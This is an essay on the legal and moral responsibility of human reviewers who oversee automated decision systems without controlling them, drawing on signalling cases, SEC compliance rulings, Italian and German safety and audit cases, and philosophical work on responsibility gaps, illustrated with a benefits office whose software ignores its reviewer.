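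In an Australian case, the court convicted a signaller but said that others were more to blame. In August 2020 a dogger, who secures loads and directs the crane driver, was helping to move steel bars on a building site near Sydney when the load pinned a worker to a deck. The dogger had told people to keep clear but had not put up barriers, although he had signed a safety plan that required them. Grammeno's *Worker pinned to deck with reo bars dogman fined* reports that he pleaded guilty to a safety offence and was fined $6,000, out of a possible $176,460. The main contractor had already been fined $225,000. The dogger's offence was failing to put up barriers, not giving a wrong signal, so the case is better evidence of how courts divide blame than of how they punish signalling errors.

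The U.S. Supreme Court's *Standard Oil Company v. Anderson* (1909) explains how somebody can be essential to a machine's work without being in charge of it. A Standard Oil employee on the dock ran a steam winch that lowered cases of oil into a ship. He could not see when to lower them, so he waited for a whistle from a man on deck who worked for the loading contractor. One day he lowered a load before the whistle and injured a man in the hold. Standard Oil argued that the winchman had become the contractor's servant because he worked to the contractor's signals. The Court disagreed because the whistles were information, not orders. It asked whose work he was doing, which usually depends on who has the power to control it, and decided that the hoisting was Standard Oil's work.

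### When the receiver is a machine

Five facts account for most of the differences between these rulings: what the signaller conveyed, whether he had checked, whether the receiver could see for itself, whether it was reasonable to rely on him, and whether he was doing a favour or a job. Checking can count against him because it makes the signal more believable, which helps to create a duty, but it can also count in his favour because the duty requires it.

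An advisory overseer is doing a job, so the courtesy argument does not help her. Her best argument from the road cases is that the receiver had to look for itself. But the courts that accept this argument assume that the receiver has a legal duty of its own. Mears was an adult with a driving licence, and Ohio law held her responsible for not looking. An AI system has no legal duties and cannot be sued. If judges applied the Ohio rule to it unchanged, they would excuse the person who gave the signal and shift responsibility to a receiver that cannot be liable.

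Somebody else must therefore hold the receiver's duty. In the winch case, the Supreme Court asked whose work was being done, which suggests that the duty here falls on the organisation that uses the system. Setting housing payments is the benefits office's work, whether a clerk or a program does it. The office is then in the position of the turning driver, and cannot defend itself by saying that its reviewer waved it through. A court following California would excuse the reviewer, while one following Indiana would ask whether she had been careless as well, and could divide the fault between her and the office. The company that built the system might also owe a duty if it had promised that the software would check each signal against the claimant's records. It is harder to say who counts as the driver of a driverless car, because the answer varies from place to place.

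Machines also differ in how much they do with a signal. An old railway ruling, excerpted in vLex's *United States v. Pennsylvania*, distinguished information from an order by asking whose mind directed the train's movement. Its example of something that does both was a trackside signal, which informs the engineer that the line is clear and orders him to run to the next block. Suppose the office's system cuts a payment whenever the reviewer clicks "approve", with no further check. Because nobody exercises any judgement about the payment after her click, the click works as an order, even if her job description calls it a recommendation. She therefore has much less claim to the excuse that someone else should have looked.

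Like the child at the Ohio kerb, a system like this cannot tell a good signal from a bad one, which is a reason for the overseer to take more care. But unlike the child's lack of judgement, the system's results from a choice, because the office could have bought or built one that checked the signals it received. The overseer's duty should therefore add to the office's, not replace it. Otherwise the Californian judges' worry about careless drivers would apply to organisations too, and an office that could pass the blame to an overseer would have less reason to pay for its own checks.

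Software also does not rely on anyone in the ordinary sense, because it does not believe that advice is sound. The people who configured it rely on the overseer when they decide which signals it will act on. Whether their reliance is reasonable depends on what they know about her view of each case, her training and her workload.

### A wrong "go" and an ignored warning

In every wave-through case that ended in liability, somebody acted on the signal and harm followed. A remote assistant gives this kind of signal when they wrongly tell a driverless car that it may proceed, as in an incident with a school bus in Austin, Texas. The benefits reviewer's request, by contrast, was a correct warning, and acting on it would have saved the man's flat.

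Someone who gives a wrong signal may not be liable if nobody follows it. In *Simpson v. Hansell-Elcock Foundry Co* (1907), decided by the Illinois Supreme Court, workers were hoisting a column when it caught on something. The foreman signalled to keep lowering, but the man holding the rope felt the change in tension and did not obey. The court held that the signal had not caused the plaintiff's injury because nobody had acted on it. By this reasoning, there is even less basis for holding a signaller liable when others ignore a correct warning.

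Whoever ran the machine usually gets the blame for ignoring a signaller. *Court sends message on crane safety after leg crushed* reports the case of Justin Bailey, an Australian truck driver who was helping a company director unload steel beams by crane. Bailey said the director lifted the load without waiting for his signal, and a beam crushed Bailey's leg. The New South Wales Supreme Court found that the company had failed to provide a safe system of work and awarded him $1.48 million.

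It is harder to say whether silence counts as a signal. Wickert describes a Connecticut case in which a driver stopped for a pedestrian but did not wave, and the court noted an earlier ruling that merely stopping cannot reasonably be taken to mean that the other lanes are clear. A reviewer who says nothing usually gives no signal either. But an office can make silence a signal, for example by telling its managers that a decision without an objection has passed review.

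The trial judge in Key v. Hamilton read the jury a general rule that would cover such an arrangement. A person who undertakes a service that protects others, whether for pay or as a favour, may be liable for carelessness if it increases the risk to them, if she has taken over a duty that someone else owed them, or if the harm happens because somebody relied on her. The appeal judges did not decide whether the rule applied to waving. It fits paid review more naturally, because the reviewer has undertaken a service.

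Under this rule, the colleague who saw the error and filed nothing could be liable if the office had dropped a second check because she was there. That is unlikely in the office as first described, because the system did not wait for her and nobody read the requests, so nobody there was relying on her silence. The tenant might have relied on it if the office had told him in the letter about his payment that a member of staff reviews every decision, and he had therefore decided not to appeal. But in that case the office would have led him to trust a review that it ignored.

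## The view that the post brings a duty to object and report

Nobody in the benefits office was relying on the colleague who saw the error and filed nothing, so reliance cannot make her responsible. But the office employed her to object to errors, and she did not object. On the third view, an adviser is responsible for doing what her post requires, not for a decision that somebody else makes. Her post requires her to notice a problem, object to it and, if nobody acts, take the objection to someone with more authority (the duty to escalate).

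The view can also apply to the reviewer who did file a request. In the case as first described, she had nobody else to tell. But suppose a manager down the corridor could restore a payment by hand. Suppose also that the reviewer saw the next morning that the payment was still at zero and did nothing more, even though she had about two months to tell the manager before the man lost his flat.

Company lawyers, auditors and safety advisers have long had influence over decisions but no final say, and regulators and criminal courts have had to decide what duties they have.

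### The lawyer who wanted a broker fired

Theodore Urban was general counsel of Ferris, Baker Watts, an American brokerage. He also sat on its board and ran its compliance department, which checks that staff obey the rules. In 2009 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused him of failing to supervise Stephen Glantz, a dishonest broker. *In the Matter of Theodore W. Urban* (2010), by the SEC's chief administrative law judge, Brenda Murray, describes what happened.

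Louis Akers, the head of Retail Sales, and his deputy recruited Glantz in 2002 with an $800,000 signing bonus. Retail Sales brought in at least 70% of the firm's revenue, and Akers tolerated no interference with it. At a meeting of branch managers, he described the firm's compliance director as a member of Hitler's Third Reich. Glantz soon became one of the firm's top earners. One of his clients, an investment fund, kept buying shares in Innotrac, a small company, largely with borrowed money. Patricia Centeno, then the chief compliance officer, repeatedly told Urban that she thought the fund was manipulating the share price, but Urban did not think the facts proved it.

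Urban had no power to fire or discipline Glantz, but he could make recommendations. In May 2003 his compliance staff warned senior managers in writing that supervision of Glantz had broken down. Urban travelled to Ohio to question Glantz and his branch manager, and Akers and his deputy promised closer supervision. A credit committee that included Urban restricted the fund's purchases and borrowing. In early 2004 he discovered that the department responsible had not applied the latest restrictions and that nobody was clearly in charge of Glantz even then. Akers's deputy then moved Glantz to a branch with a stronger manager, but Glantz was seldom there.

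In December 2004 a compliance officer called three of Glantz's customers, who knew nothing about recent trades in their accounts. Within days Urban told Akers that Glantz should be fired, and Akers screamed at him. Urban put his recommendation in writing the next day, adding that Glantz had "no credibility and does not appear to deserve any".

Akers refused, but offered to supervise Glantz himself under thirteen written conditions, and Urban accepted this as the next best option. One condition required Akers to speak to at least three of Glantz's customers every month. When the compliance department reminded him, he called the same three customers again. Glantz stayed for another year and later pleaded guilty to securities fraud. The firm paid about $8.5 million to the fund's receiver and to Glantz's customers.

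### Influence everywhere except where it mattered

The statute punishes a failure to supervise only if the wrongdoer was subject to the accused person's supervision. The SEC's test is whether the accused had the "requisite degree of responsibility, ability or authority to affect the conduct" of the wrongdoer. Murray found that Urban met this test but had none of a supervisor's traditional powers. People at the firm treated his opinions on legal matters as authoritative, and its business units generally followed his recommendations. He had also dealt with Glantz on the credit committee's behalf.

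However, Murray noted in the same sentence that Retail Sales, the department that controlled Glantz, did not follow his recommendations. If the test is whether someone could affect one person's conduct, the relevant measure should be how often Akers took Urban's advice about brokers, not how often everyone else took his advice about other things. A benefits reviewer might likewise succeed with every request to correct a misspelt name and with none to correct a miscounted wage. Her overall success rate would be weak evidence of whether she could have saved the man's flat.

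Murray seems to have been uneasy about the result. She wrote that earlier cases required it, and she agreed with expert witnesses on both sides that the test, taken literally, would give Glantz many supervisors.

She nevertheless cleared Urban, because he had acted reasonably. Senior managers had repeatedly assured him that they were supervising Glantz, and he had followed up with them and with his own staff. The SEC's enforcement lawyers argued that he should have gone to the board or its executive committee and, if they did nothing, resigned and told the regulators. Murray thought going to the board would have achieved nothing. The chief executive, Roger Calvert, deferred to Akers on Retail Sales, the other directors looked to Calvert, and four of the twelve directors apart from Akers worked for Akers. She would not require Urban to do "what his best judgment told him was futile".

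This reasoning is persuasive about the board but weaker about the regulators, who did not defer to Akers. SEC examiners interviewed Urban at least three times during a routine inspection in early 2004. He did not mention Glantz's supervision, and they did not ask about it. His department did report Glantz to the New York Stock Exchange in January 2005 for trading without written permission, although the enforcement lawyers thought the report disclosed too little.

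### Where the test came from

The SEC had set out the test in *In the Matter of John H. Gutfreund* (1992), after a scandal at the investment bank Salomon Brothers. Paul Mozer, who ran its government bond trading, had made a false bid for $3.15 billion of Treasury notes in a customer's name. Senior executives learned of the bid in late April 1991. Donald Feuerstein, the chief legal officer, told them that it was a criminal act and they should report it to the government. They agreed, and he pressed them again in May and June, but they did not report it until August. Mozer made two more unauthorised bids in the meantime.

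Feuerstein had told the right people more than once exactly what was wrong, but the SEC thought he should have done more. He had not started an inquiry, recommended limits on Mozer's trading or told the compliance department, which reported to him. The SEC did not charge him, but used his case to explain what it expected of others. A legal officer whom management asks to help deal with serious misconduct must not be a "mere bystander". He should check that managers carry out his recommendations or acceptable alternatives. If they do nothing, he should consider further steps, such as going to the board, resigning or telling regulators.

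Mozer's direct superior, John Meriwether, also thought of himself as an adviser once he had taken the matter to his own bosses. He said he believed he could recommend disciplining Mozer but not do it alone. The SEC disagreed. A person with real authority keeps it after passing a problem upwards, so Meriwether remained in charge of Mozer until somebody told him otherwise. The SEC suspended him from the industry for three months and fined him $50,000.

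The Urban case never settled how far the test extends. On appeal, two commissioners took opposite sides and the other three did not take part, so the SEC dismissed the case in January 2012 (*In the Matter of Theodore W. Urban*, 2012). Murray's decision therefore has no legal effect and neither side can rely on it as precedent, but her reasoning is still the most detailed account of what an adviser like Urban should do.

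The following year, SEC staff were more cautious in *Frequently Asked Questions about Liability of Compliance and Legal Personnel at Broker-Dealers* (2013). They wrote that nobody becomes a supervisor merely by giving advice, sitting on a committee or helping to fix a problem. They also suggested asking whether the person could have prevented the violation from continuing, which is closer to a test of control than of influence.

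How much this narrowed the law is debatable, because the staff kept the wording of the 1992 test and their views do not bind the Commission. The law firm Debevoise & Plimpton (2013) thought the guidance seemed to confirm that only people who truly supervise are liable. Another firm, WilmerHale, took it to mean that legal and compliance staff are not liable merely for being ineffective (*SEC Staff Issues FAQs on the Liability of Compliance and Legal Personnel*). But the lawyer Ivan Knauer concluded in *SEC Hits 'Reset' on Failure to Supervise Liability* that the standard had not changed.

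The staff also said that people who are not supervisors have a duty to escalate. Compliance staff should tell a wrongdoer's direct supervisors about warning signs and keep following up, and may need to go to someone more senior if nobody deals with the problem. This duty fits Urban's position better than Murray's finding did, because it requires him to press his objection without treating him as if he ran Retail Sales. An adviser who neglects this duty might lose her job, but she would be punished under the statute only if she was also a supervisor.

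### Two kinds of safety adviser in Italy

In Italy, the head of a company's prevention and protection service (RSPP) advises the employer on workplace safety but does not make the decisions. The Corte di Cassazione, the country's highest court for criminal cases, once held that an RSPP is not, as such, responsible for the choice of safety measures. Consulenti del Lavoro di Milano's *Dubbi e contrasti* (2024) reports that, under a safety code adopted in 2008, the judges now hold an RSPP responsible for an accident that stems from a danger he had a duty to know about and report. An RSPP therefore cannot avoid responsibility by failing to inspect the workplace.

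Workers also elect or designate their own safety representative, the RLS, to speak for them. In September 2023, apparently for the first time, the Corte di Cassazione upheld the conviction of a safety representative for a fatal accident (*Cass. pen., Sez. IV, n. 38914*, 2023). A company had hired a man as a technical clerk but used him in its warehouse, without training him to drive the forklift. He lifted a load of steel tubes onto a shelf, climbed up to straighten it, and died when the tubes fell on him. The court upheld the negligent homicide convictions of both the employer and the safety representative. The representative had not pressed for safety measures, asked the employer to train the man or told management about the risk.

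His lawyers argued, much as an advisory overseer would, that he could only give opinions, which the employer was free to disregard. They added that the employer already knew the man was driving the forklift, so a warning would very probably have changed nothing. The judges held that the representative's omissions had contributed to the death. They relied on Article 113 of the criminal code, which punishes people who cause a harm through their combined negligence, and said the case did not depend on whether he had a legal duty to prevent the death. They dismissed the argument about the warning in a single sentence, as conjecture and beside the point.

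A witness said that the company's RSPP, by contrast, had expressly told the employer to train the workers, particularly on the forklift. The trial court acquitted him, though the Cassazione did not say the warning was the reason.

Brambilla, a criminal law researcher, reports that the ruling dismayed commentators and the public. The labour lawyer Paolo Pascucci (2023), in *Per un dibattito sulla responsabilità penale del RLS*, objected that the judges had misread the post. The safety code gives a representative *attribuzioni*, which Pascucci understands as rights and powers, but the judges repeatedly called them *compiti*, or tasks. The Cassazione had itself contrasted the representative's *attribuzioni* with the employer's obligations, in a passage that Wikilabour (2023) quotes. If Pascucci is right, the representative broke no duty by staying silent. Similarly, a tenant has a right to complain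 about a broken stair, but few people would prosecute him for not complaining if a neighbour fell. Pascucci thinks workers should deal with a poor representative by withdrawing their trust.

Beniamino Deidda, in *Una china pericolosa* ("A dangerous slope"), argued that the ruling shifts responsibility for organising safety from employers to workers. The ruling may apply less widely than such critics fear. Luciano Vella points out that the convicted man also sat on the company's board, which gave him more power than most representatives have. However, the judges reasoned from his role as a representative, not from his board seat.

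Pascucci's objection applies to some people who oversee AI systems but not others. A tenants' group that the benefits office invites to comment on its software has a right to object, but does no wrong if it misses an error. The reviewer is more like an RSPP, because the office employs her to find and report errors.

### An auditor who kept quiet

In July 2009 Germany's Federal Court of Justice, in case 5 StR 394/08, upheld the conviction of a lawyer who ran the legal department and internal audit at Berlin's public street-cleaning company. The company had been charging property owners too much because of a mistake in its calculations. Staff discovered the mistake, but a member of the management board had them leave it in the next set of charges. The lawyer, whose job was plainly to check, knew this and told neither the board's chairman nor the supervisory board. The court held that by failing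 to act he had helped to commit a fraud.

He did not set the charges, and his duty came from the post he had accepted. The judges found that this duty extended to the property owners who paid the bills, because the company was a public body bound to charge people lawfully. An auditor at a private company might owe the duty only to the company. A reviewer in a public benefits office could owe claimants a similar duty. The judges added that compliance officers will regularly have a duty to prevent crimes that a company's staff commit in the course of its business, but they did not need this remark to decide the case.

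The lawyer's silence is easier to condemn than the benefits colleague's, because he knew that an executive was deliberately overcharging people. The colleague saw an innocent mistake, which is a good reason not to treat her as a criminal, but she still had a duty to point out the mistake.

### What discharges the duty

An objection has to be clear enough for a busy person to understand. In February 2004 Urban wrote to the credit committee that nobody was clearly responsible for Glantz's day-to-day supervision. But the memo was mainly about the fund's debt, which had passed $18 million, and the committee concentrated on that. Calvert later complained that Urban had hidden the point about supervision. This was a poor excuse from a chief executive, and Murray did not find Calvert credible, but he could not have used it if Urban had raised the point in a separate memo. In the benefits office,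 a good objection would say that the system had counted one job twice because the employer changed its name, and that the payment should therefore not be zero, which is much clearer than "please review this case".

The objection should also leave a record. Centeno had the May 2003 warning addressed to Calvert and other senior people so that they could not later claim ignorance. Urban was less careful in December 2004. He believed he had given Calvert a copy of his memo recommending that the firm fire Glantz, but Calvert denied it, the memo did not list him as a recipient, and a search of his files found no copy. Urban had to rely on a judge believing him. It would be unfair to blame a reviewer for having no record if the software deletes her requests.

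If nobody acts, the adviser should go to someone who can. How soon depends on the harm. A reviewer might reasonably give her manager a few days to restore a payment, but not if the bailiffs are coming in the morning. She should also check what happened afterwards. The credit committee imposed new restrictions on the fund in September 2003, but Urban did not learn until January that nobody had applied them.

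She does not have to keep objecting forever. If a manager with the authority to decide has understood her point and rejected it for a reason, she has usually done her job, even if she still disagrees. Her duty continues if the decision is plainly unlawful or seriously endangers someone, because the manager has no authority to accept the risk on the victim's behalf. It also continues if the manager agrees but does nothing, as the executives at Salomon did. Feuerstein had received no answer that could have settled the matter, so he had reason to keep pressing.

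American workplace-safety policy also requires employers who can't fix a hazard to warn their workers about it. In 1999 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued a policy, CPL 2-0.124, for sites that several employers share. Suppose a painting firm's workers are on scaffolding with a missing guard rail, and the firm has no authority to repair it. Inspectors can still cite the firm unless it asks the employer that created or controls the hazard to correct it, tells its own workers about the danger, and takes reasonable alternative steps to protect them. In extreme cases, such as imminent danger, the firm must also take them off the job.

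A painting firm has more power than the benefits reviewer, since it can order its own workers off the scaffolding. But the policy shows that someone who cannot remove a hazard may still be able to do something useful, and that asking another person to remove it may not be enough. If the office's rules allow it, the reviewer could write to the man, explain the mistake and tell him how to appeal. She could do this without an override, and the letter could work even if her manager ignored her.

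The warning must say what the danger is, though. Urban's firm sometimes sent letters to customers whose accounts looked suspicious, urging them to review the account with their broker or branch manager, but the letters didn't mention what had worried the compliance staff. In 2005 the firm sent these letters to some of Glantz's customers, with copies to Glantz.

### When the objection might have been ignored

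An employer can discipline an adviser for staying silent even if she says that nobody would have listened. The SEC's rule similarly punishes unreasonable supervision, and in the Salomon case the SEC wrote only that limits on Mozer "might" have prevented his later violations. But a court would ordinarily need to find that the adviser's silence made a difference before holding her responsible for the harm itself.

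For this reason, the Cassazione rejected the safety representative's defence too quickly. The court may have been right that he was only guessing what the employer would have done. But it upheld his conviction for a death, not for neglecting his role, so the employer's likely response mattered. If the employer would have ignored any warning, it is hard to see how the lack of one contributed to the man's death. Article 113 may allow a looser connection when several people are careless together, but the judges did not explain what that connection was.

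Murray took a similar claim seriously because she had evidence for it. Several witnesses described how Calvert gave way to Akers, and none of the directors who testified could recall the board considering a broker's misconduct unless it had already cost the firm money. Urban had also asked Akers and been refused, which gave Urban some evidence about whether asking worked. The representative lacked that evidence, having never asked.

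The number of people an adviser could have told matters too. Suppose the benefits colleague could have gone to three managers, each with a 30% chance of restoring the payment. Any one of them would probably have done nothing. But if they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them would have acted is

1 − (1 − 0.3)³ = 1 − 0.343 = 0.657,

or about 66%. So her failure to tell any of them probably did cost the man his flat, although each manager, considered alone, would have given her an excuse.

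The calculation fails if the managers all follow the same person. At Urban's firm the directors followed Calvert, who deferred to Akers, so telling all of them would have been little better than telling Akers again. Telling an outsider who makes up her own mind, such as a regulator, can raise the chance of success more than telling several more managers. So can telling the person at risk, who has the strongest reason to act.

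Accepting futility too readily as an excuse would require less of advisers in organisations that listen badly, because advisers there can more easily show that objecting was pointless. A better rule would excuse an adviser from repeating an objection to people who have already rejected it, but not from trying another route open to her.

### Punishing the people who speak up

Critics of this duty worry that it falls hardest on the people who try to help. Murray called Urban the only person in the firm's management who had tried to deal with Glantz. Yet the SEC pursued Urban for more than two years, and he lost his job and much of his professional reputation. By the time of Murray's decision, Akers had left with a severance deal, and Akers's deputy was the only one of the managers who were undeniably Glantz's supervisors to have been called to account.

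The SEC's test makes the problem worse because a lawyer can become a supervisor by helping to deal with misconduct, and so has less to fear by staying out of it. Knauer warned that legal and compliance staff might prefer ignorance to action. Several outside parties filed briefs in Urban's appeal, and according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the judge's broad definition could have covered many professionals doing ordinary work. In Italy, Pascucci feared that the 2023 ruling would discourage people from becoming safety representatives, and Alessandra Ingrao asked how to avoid "defensive" representation. The union Unione Sindacale di Base argued in *La Corte di Cassazione condanna un datore di lavoro ed un Rls* (2023) that representatives need skills and real freedom to act, not criminal convictions.

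Much of this objection concerns duties that begin when someone gets involved. If the duty comes with the post instead, as it does for the Italian RSPP, a reviewer gains nothing by looking away, because she was supposed to look. It should then be enough for her to show that she objected clearly and took the matter further when nobody responded. She should be able to show this without first going through a long hearing, since Urban won before Murray but did not get his career back.

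This does not remove the risk of angering a manager, and an office that punishes reviewers for escalating has little right to complain when they stop. It also does not help the reviewer who has only 72 seconds for each file. If she is held responsible for every error she misses, her safest course is to object to all 400 files a day. Her manager could not read so many objections, and the one about the man's wages would be lost among them. Her duty should therefore cover errors that a careful person would notice in the time she has, and she should be free to pass a file she has no reason to doubt.

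## The view that accepting the post means accepting responsibility

On the fourth view, an overseer may be responsible for the lost flat because she took the job, even if she objected properly and the office ignored her. By objecting, she would have met her duty to object and escalate, which covers only what she does in her post, and the loss would not be her fault under that duty. But suppose her contract said plainly that she could file requests and that the system might ignore them. On this view, she signed it freely and could have worked elsewhere if she did not want to answer for decisions she could not change.

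Philosophers who think people can take on responsibility without control disagree about whether this means taking on blame, a duty to make amends, or only a duty to explain.

### Signing a blank check

The boldest version of this view comes from a debate about weapons. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagined a robot that chose its own targets and killed soldiers who were surrendering. He argued that punishing the robot would be pointless because it cannot suffer, and that punishing its commander would be unfair because she did not control its choice. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use such robots, since someone must be responsible for what happens in war.

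Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, replied that a person of high enough rank could agree in advance to accept blame and punishment for whatever the robots did. They call this "blank check" responsibility and would make it a condition of holding the office. The agreement connects the person to the act, much as an agreement among speakers connects the word "chair" to chairs. They admit that blaming someone without a causal link is normally scapegoating, but they think free and informed consent makes it fair. The officer gives up some freedom in return for the prestige of the post, and gets the praise if the robots behave well. They compare the officer to a ship's captain, who takes the blame for subordinates' misconduct as part of the job.

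Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse such weapons. They expect the threat of punishment to make commanders careful, and they think armies should not deploy the robots if nobody will accept responsibility for them.

That incentive works only if the person signing can keep the robots out of the war. The benefits reviewer has no such power, because if she refuses to sign, the office can run the system anyway and find someone else. The proposal therefore suits the head of the office much better than the reviewer, even if neither controls any particular decision.

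Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, objects that nobody can become blameworthy just by agreeing to it. Blaming someone means finding a moral fault in them, which requires that they acted wrongly without justification or excuse. The commander deserves blame if she was at fault, whether or not she signed. Her signature cannot make blame fitting otherwise, just as people cannot come to deserve hatred by announcing that they do.

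Under strict liability, the law does punish some offences without proof of fault. Kiener replies that these offences are usually minor, carry little stigma and place the burden on whoever gains most from a risky activity. Punishing a commander for a massacre meets none of these conditions. The arrangement would be fairer if she could accept or refuse liability as she went along, but then she might refuse, leaving nobody liable.

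Kiener is right about blame, but consent can transfer other burdens. Someone who guarantees a friend's rent owes the landlord money if the friend stops paying, though she has done nothing wrong. A reviewer could promise to compensate claimants in the same way. The promise would be foolish, and worth little to claimants, since the office has far more money than the reviewer.

Signing can also be wrong in itself. Someone who knows that a system makes serious mistakes, and that her signature will persuade the office to switch it on, deserves some blame for the results. But she deserves it for recklessly helping to launch a bad system, and a clause in her contract accepting responsibility does not make her more blameworthy.

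### A duty to answer

Kiener thinks people can take on something lighter, which he calls answerability. It is a duty to explain the harm to those who have a right to ask, and it may lead to further duties to apologise, find out how the victims are and help prevent the harm from happening again. People can take it on before or after the harm, by saying that they do.

Kiener compares taking on answerability to making a promise. If a friend promises to help you move house, you gain a claim on her help, and only you can release her from it. Someone who takes on answerability likewise gives the victim a claim to an explanation. Kiener thinks victims want to be owed an explanation, not just offered one, because the obligation is a recognition that their injury was more than bad luck or a matter for the insurers.

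In Kiener's view, only people involved in developing or using the system can take on answerability. A stranger who claimed responsibility might insult the victim or draw attention away from those who should answer. Taking on answerability is usually optional, but it may be obligatory when the harm is severe and nobody else could meaningfully do it. An employer can also make it a condition of a job, because having to answer is a much smaller burden than punishment.

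The reviewer can answer some of the man's questions and explain the mistake about his employer. But she cannot tell him why the system did not act on her request or stop it from making the same mistake again. If the office wants her to answer for its decisions, it must give her the records, and someone who can change the system must answer for the rest.

Kiener later argued in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, not a gap. Kiener's book (2025) defends strict moral answerability, a duty to answer that does not depend on fault. On that view, what anyone signed would matter less. But strict answerability still depends on a person's conduct, so it fits those who built or launched the system better than a reviewer who tried to correct it.

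### Moral entanglement

*Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) arrives at similar duties that don't depend on a signature. In one example, a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents did not do it, but they should apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help to clean up. If they only told the child off, as a stranger at the next table might, they would have failed to understand something about being parents.

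Goetze calls their position moral entanglement, which arises when it is unclear where one's own agency ends and another's behaviour begins. Entangled people are not to blame, but they have reasons to do much of what a guilty person ought to do, including apologising, compensating and explaining.

Goetze applies this mainly to computing professionals, whose choices of training data and goals shape what a system does, but also to the people who authorise and use it. The reviewer is less entangled than they are. Her request opposed the cut, so it is fairly clear where her agency ended. Still, she works for the office that made the decision, and Goetze thinks employees can have reason to apologise for harm their company did without their involvement. She may also wonder whether a clearer request would have worked. Goetze finds a similar doubt in Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who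 runs over a child through no fault of his own.

Goetze holds that entanglement is stronger when the connection matters more to a person's identity, and that only strong entanglement creates duties. This seems right for parents but awkward at work. It would mean that a reviewer who cared deeply about claimants owed the man more than a colleague who thought only of her wages, yet an office should expect the same explanation from both.

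### How staying can contribute

An overseer can also contribute to harm by making a system look better supervised than it is. *Advice and Dissent*, a book from the 1970s about American science advisers, describes how officials had learned to use advisers to mislead Congress and the public about the technical basis of their decisions. An adviser might give sound advice in private and still help the deception by staying in the post. The benefits office could similarly tell the local council that a trained member of staff reviews every decision, which would be true but would leave out that nobody reads her requests.

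Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), hold that blame for complicity depends on four things: how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the accomplice is for her own act, how much that act contributes to the wrong, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. According to the summary in *On complicity and compromise* (2017), they distinguish complicity from joint wrongdoing, in which every participant bears full responsibility for the outcome.

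A counting error in software is not wrongdoing, so the reviewer cannot be complicit in it. The office does wrong if it keeps running the system while assuring people that somebody checks it. The reviewer's presence contributes a great deal to this wrong if the council would have shut the system down without a reviewer, but very little if the council never asked about one. She can be partly to blame without sharing the office's purpose, but only if she knows that she is contributing to what the office does and that it is wrong. A reviewer who believes that a manager reads her requests is therefore not complicit.

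She can also contribute less without leaving. She could tell the council that her requests go unanswered, or ask the office to describe her job accurately in its letters to claimants.

### The defences open to an adviser

Thompson (2004), in *The Responsibility of Advisers*, criticises three claims used to clear government advisers of all moral responsibility: that the adviser did not cause the outcome, that she did not intend it, and that her role was only to advise. Thompson argues that none is enough by itself, but that each has something to contribute if suitably modified.

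Thompson is discussing advice that officials follow, whereas the system ignored the reviewer's advice. All three defences therefore work well for her if the complaint is about the cut in the man's payment, but less well if it is that she let the office use her as reassurance. Her presence helped to provide that reassurance, and "I only advise" is a poor reply if she knows the office is presenting her as a safeguard.

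An overseer might add that somebody else would have taken the job. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, rejects this as a general excuse because it would also clear everyone who might have replaced her, leaving nobody responsible. Thompson also thinks officials who say "I had no choice" usually mean that they disliked all their options. Critics should ask which options those officials realistically had.

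The same chapter proposes appointing overseers to monitor how an organisation works and to make or recommend changes. Thompson would blame them for failing to do that job, provided they were independent and well informed. A similar limit is sensible for advisory posts in general. Someone who accepts one accepts blame only for failing to monitor or recommend, because she can control whether she does both.

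### When to resign

One ignored request is not a reason for an overseer to leave. A speaker in Canadian parliamentary records on openparliament.ca said that if senior public servants had to resign whenever someone misrepresented their advice, the country would soon run out of competent ones brave enough to disagree with ministers.

Staying in a post can also keep out someone worse. *Thompson moral responsibility of public officials*, a set of student notes on an earlier article by Thompson, gives the example of Gerstein, a Nazi officer who stayed for that reason. Lepora and Goodin likewise think complicity, though wrong in itself, may be the right choice if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. Refusing to take part does not guarantee innocence either. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that a commander who avoids a more precise AI-enabled option merely because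 it is less proven accepts harm he could have prevented.

As a rough calculation, suppose the reviewer gets five more payments corrected each month than her likely successor would, and that resigning publicly would have a 10% chance of getting the office to fix the system, sparing 40 claimants a month. Leaving would then spare 0.1 × 40 = 4 claimants a month on average, so she does slightly more good by staying. If the chance were 20%, leaving would spare eight, and she should go. If she resigned quietly, the office would probably just replace her and leave the system as it is.

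She has to guess these numbers, and someone who needs the salary may overestimate the good she does by staying. Keeping a record of what her requests achieve would make it harder to overestimate. If they achieve nothing, and the office goes on using her as reassurance after she has objected, she should leave if she can afford to. Whatever the result of the calculation, she should also refuse to certify files she has not read, and be prepared to lose her job over it.

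### Two people sign

Suppose the office asks a new deputy director, on £150,000 a year, to sign a statement accepting full responsibility for the system. She can recommend changes to it, but a government department decides whether to make them. She has read test results showing that one in 200 of its decisions is seriously wrong, she knows that nobody reads the reviewers' requests, and she has another job offer.

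She consents as freely as people usually do when they take a job. She understands the general risk, though she cannot know whom the system will harm. By signing, she takes on a duty to answer to the man who lost his flat. She also deserves blame for lending her authority to a review process she knew did not work. But she is not to blame for every wrong payment as if she had decided each one herself.

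Suppose that a contract worker has reviewed files for six months, and his manager tells him to sign the same statement or lose his job. He has no savings and his rent is due. Champagne and Tonkens say that a person forced to accept such an agreement is not liable, and that whoever forced him arguably is. They also meant the arrangement for people of high standing who get something in return, while this worker only keeps the job he already had.

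The office might reply that every job has conditions and that the worker is free to leave. That would be more convincing if it had told him about this condition before he started. It is using his need for the wage to make him accept a new burden without more pay or power. *What is complicity?* summarises Lepora and Goodin's view that someone who contributes to a wrong knowingly but not voluntarily is complicit but not blameworthy. The worker has some choice, so he may deserve a little blame for staying, but much less than the deputy director. He remains responsible for reviewing the files carefully, whether or not he signs.

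Most overseers are somewhere between these two. If nobody told the benefits reviewer beforehand that her requests would go unread, she did not agree to that by taking the job. Once she finds out, she is choosing whether to stay, and how free that choice is depends on her savings and her chances of finding other work.

### What the victim gets

Champagne and Tonkens concede that punishing the person who signed may not satisfy victims, but they think some fair retribution is better than none. The man who lost his flat more urgently needs his payment restored. Having someone take the blame would not do that, but a named person with a duty to explain the decision could help him win his appeal.

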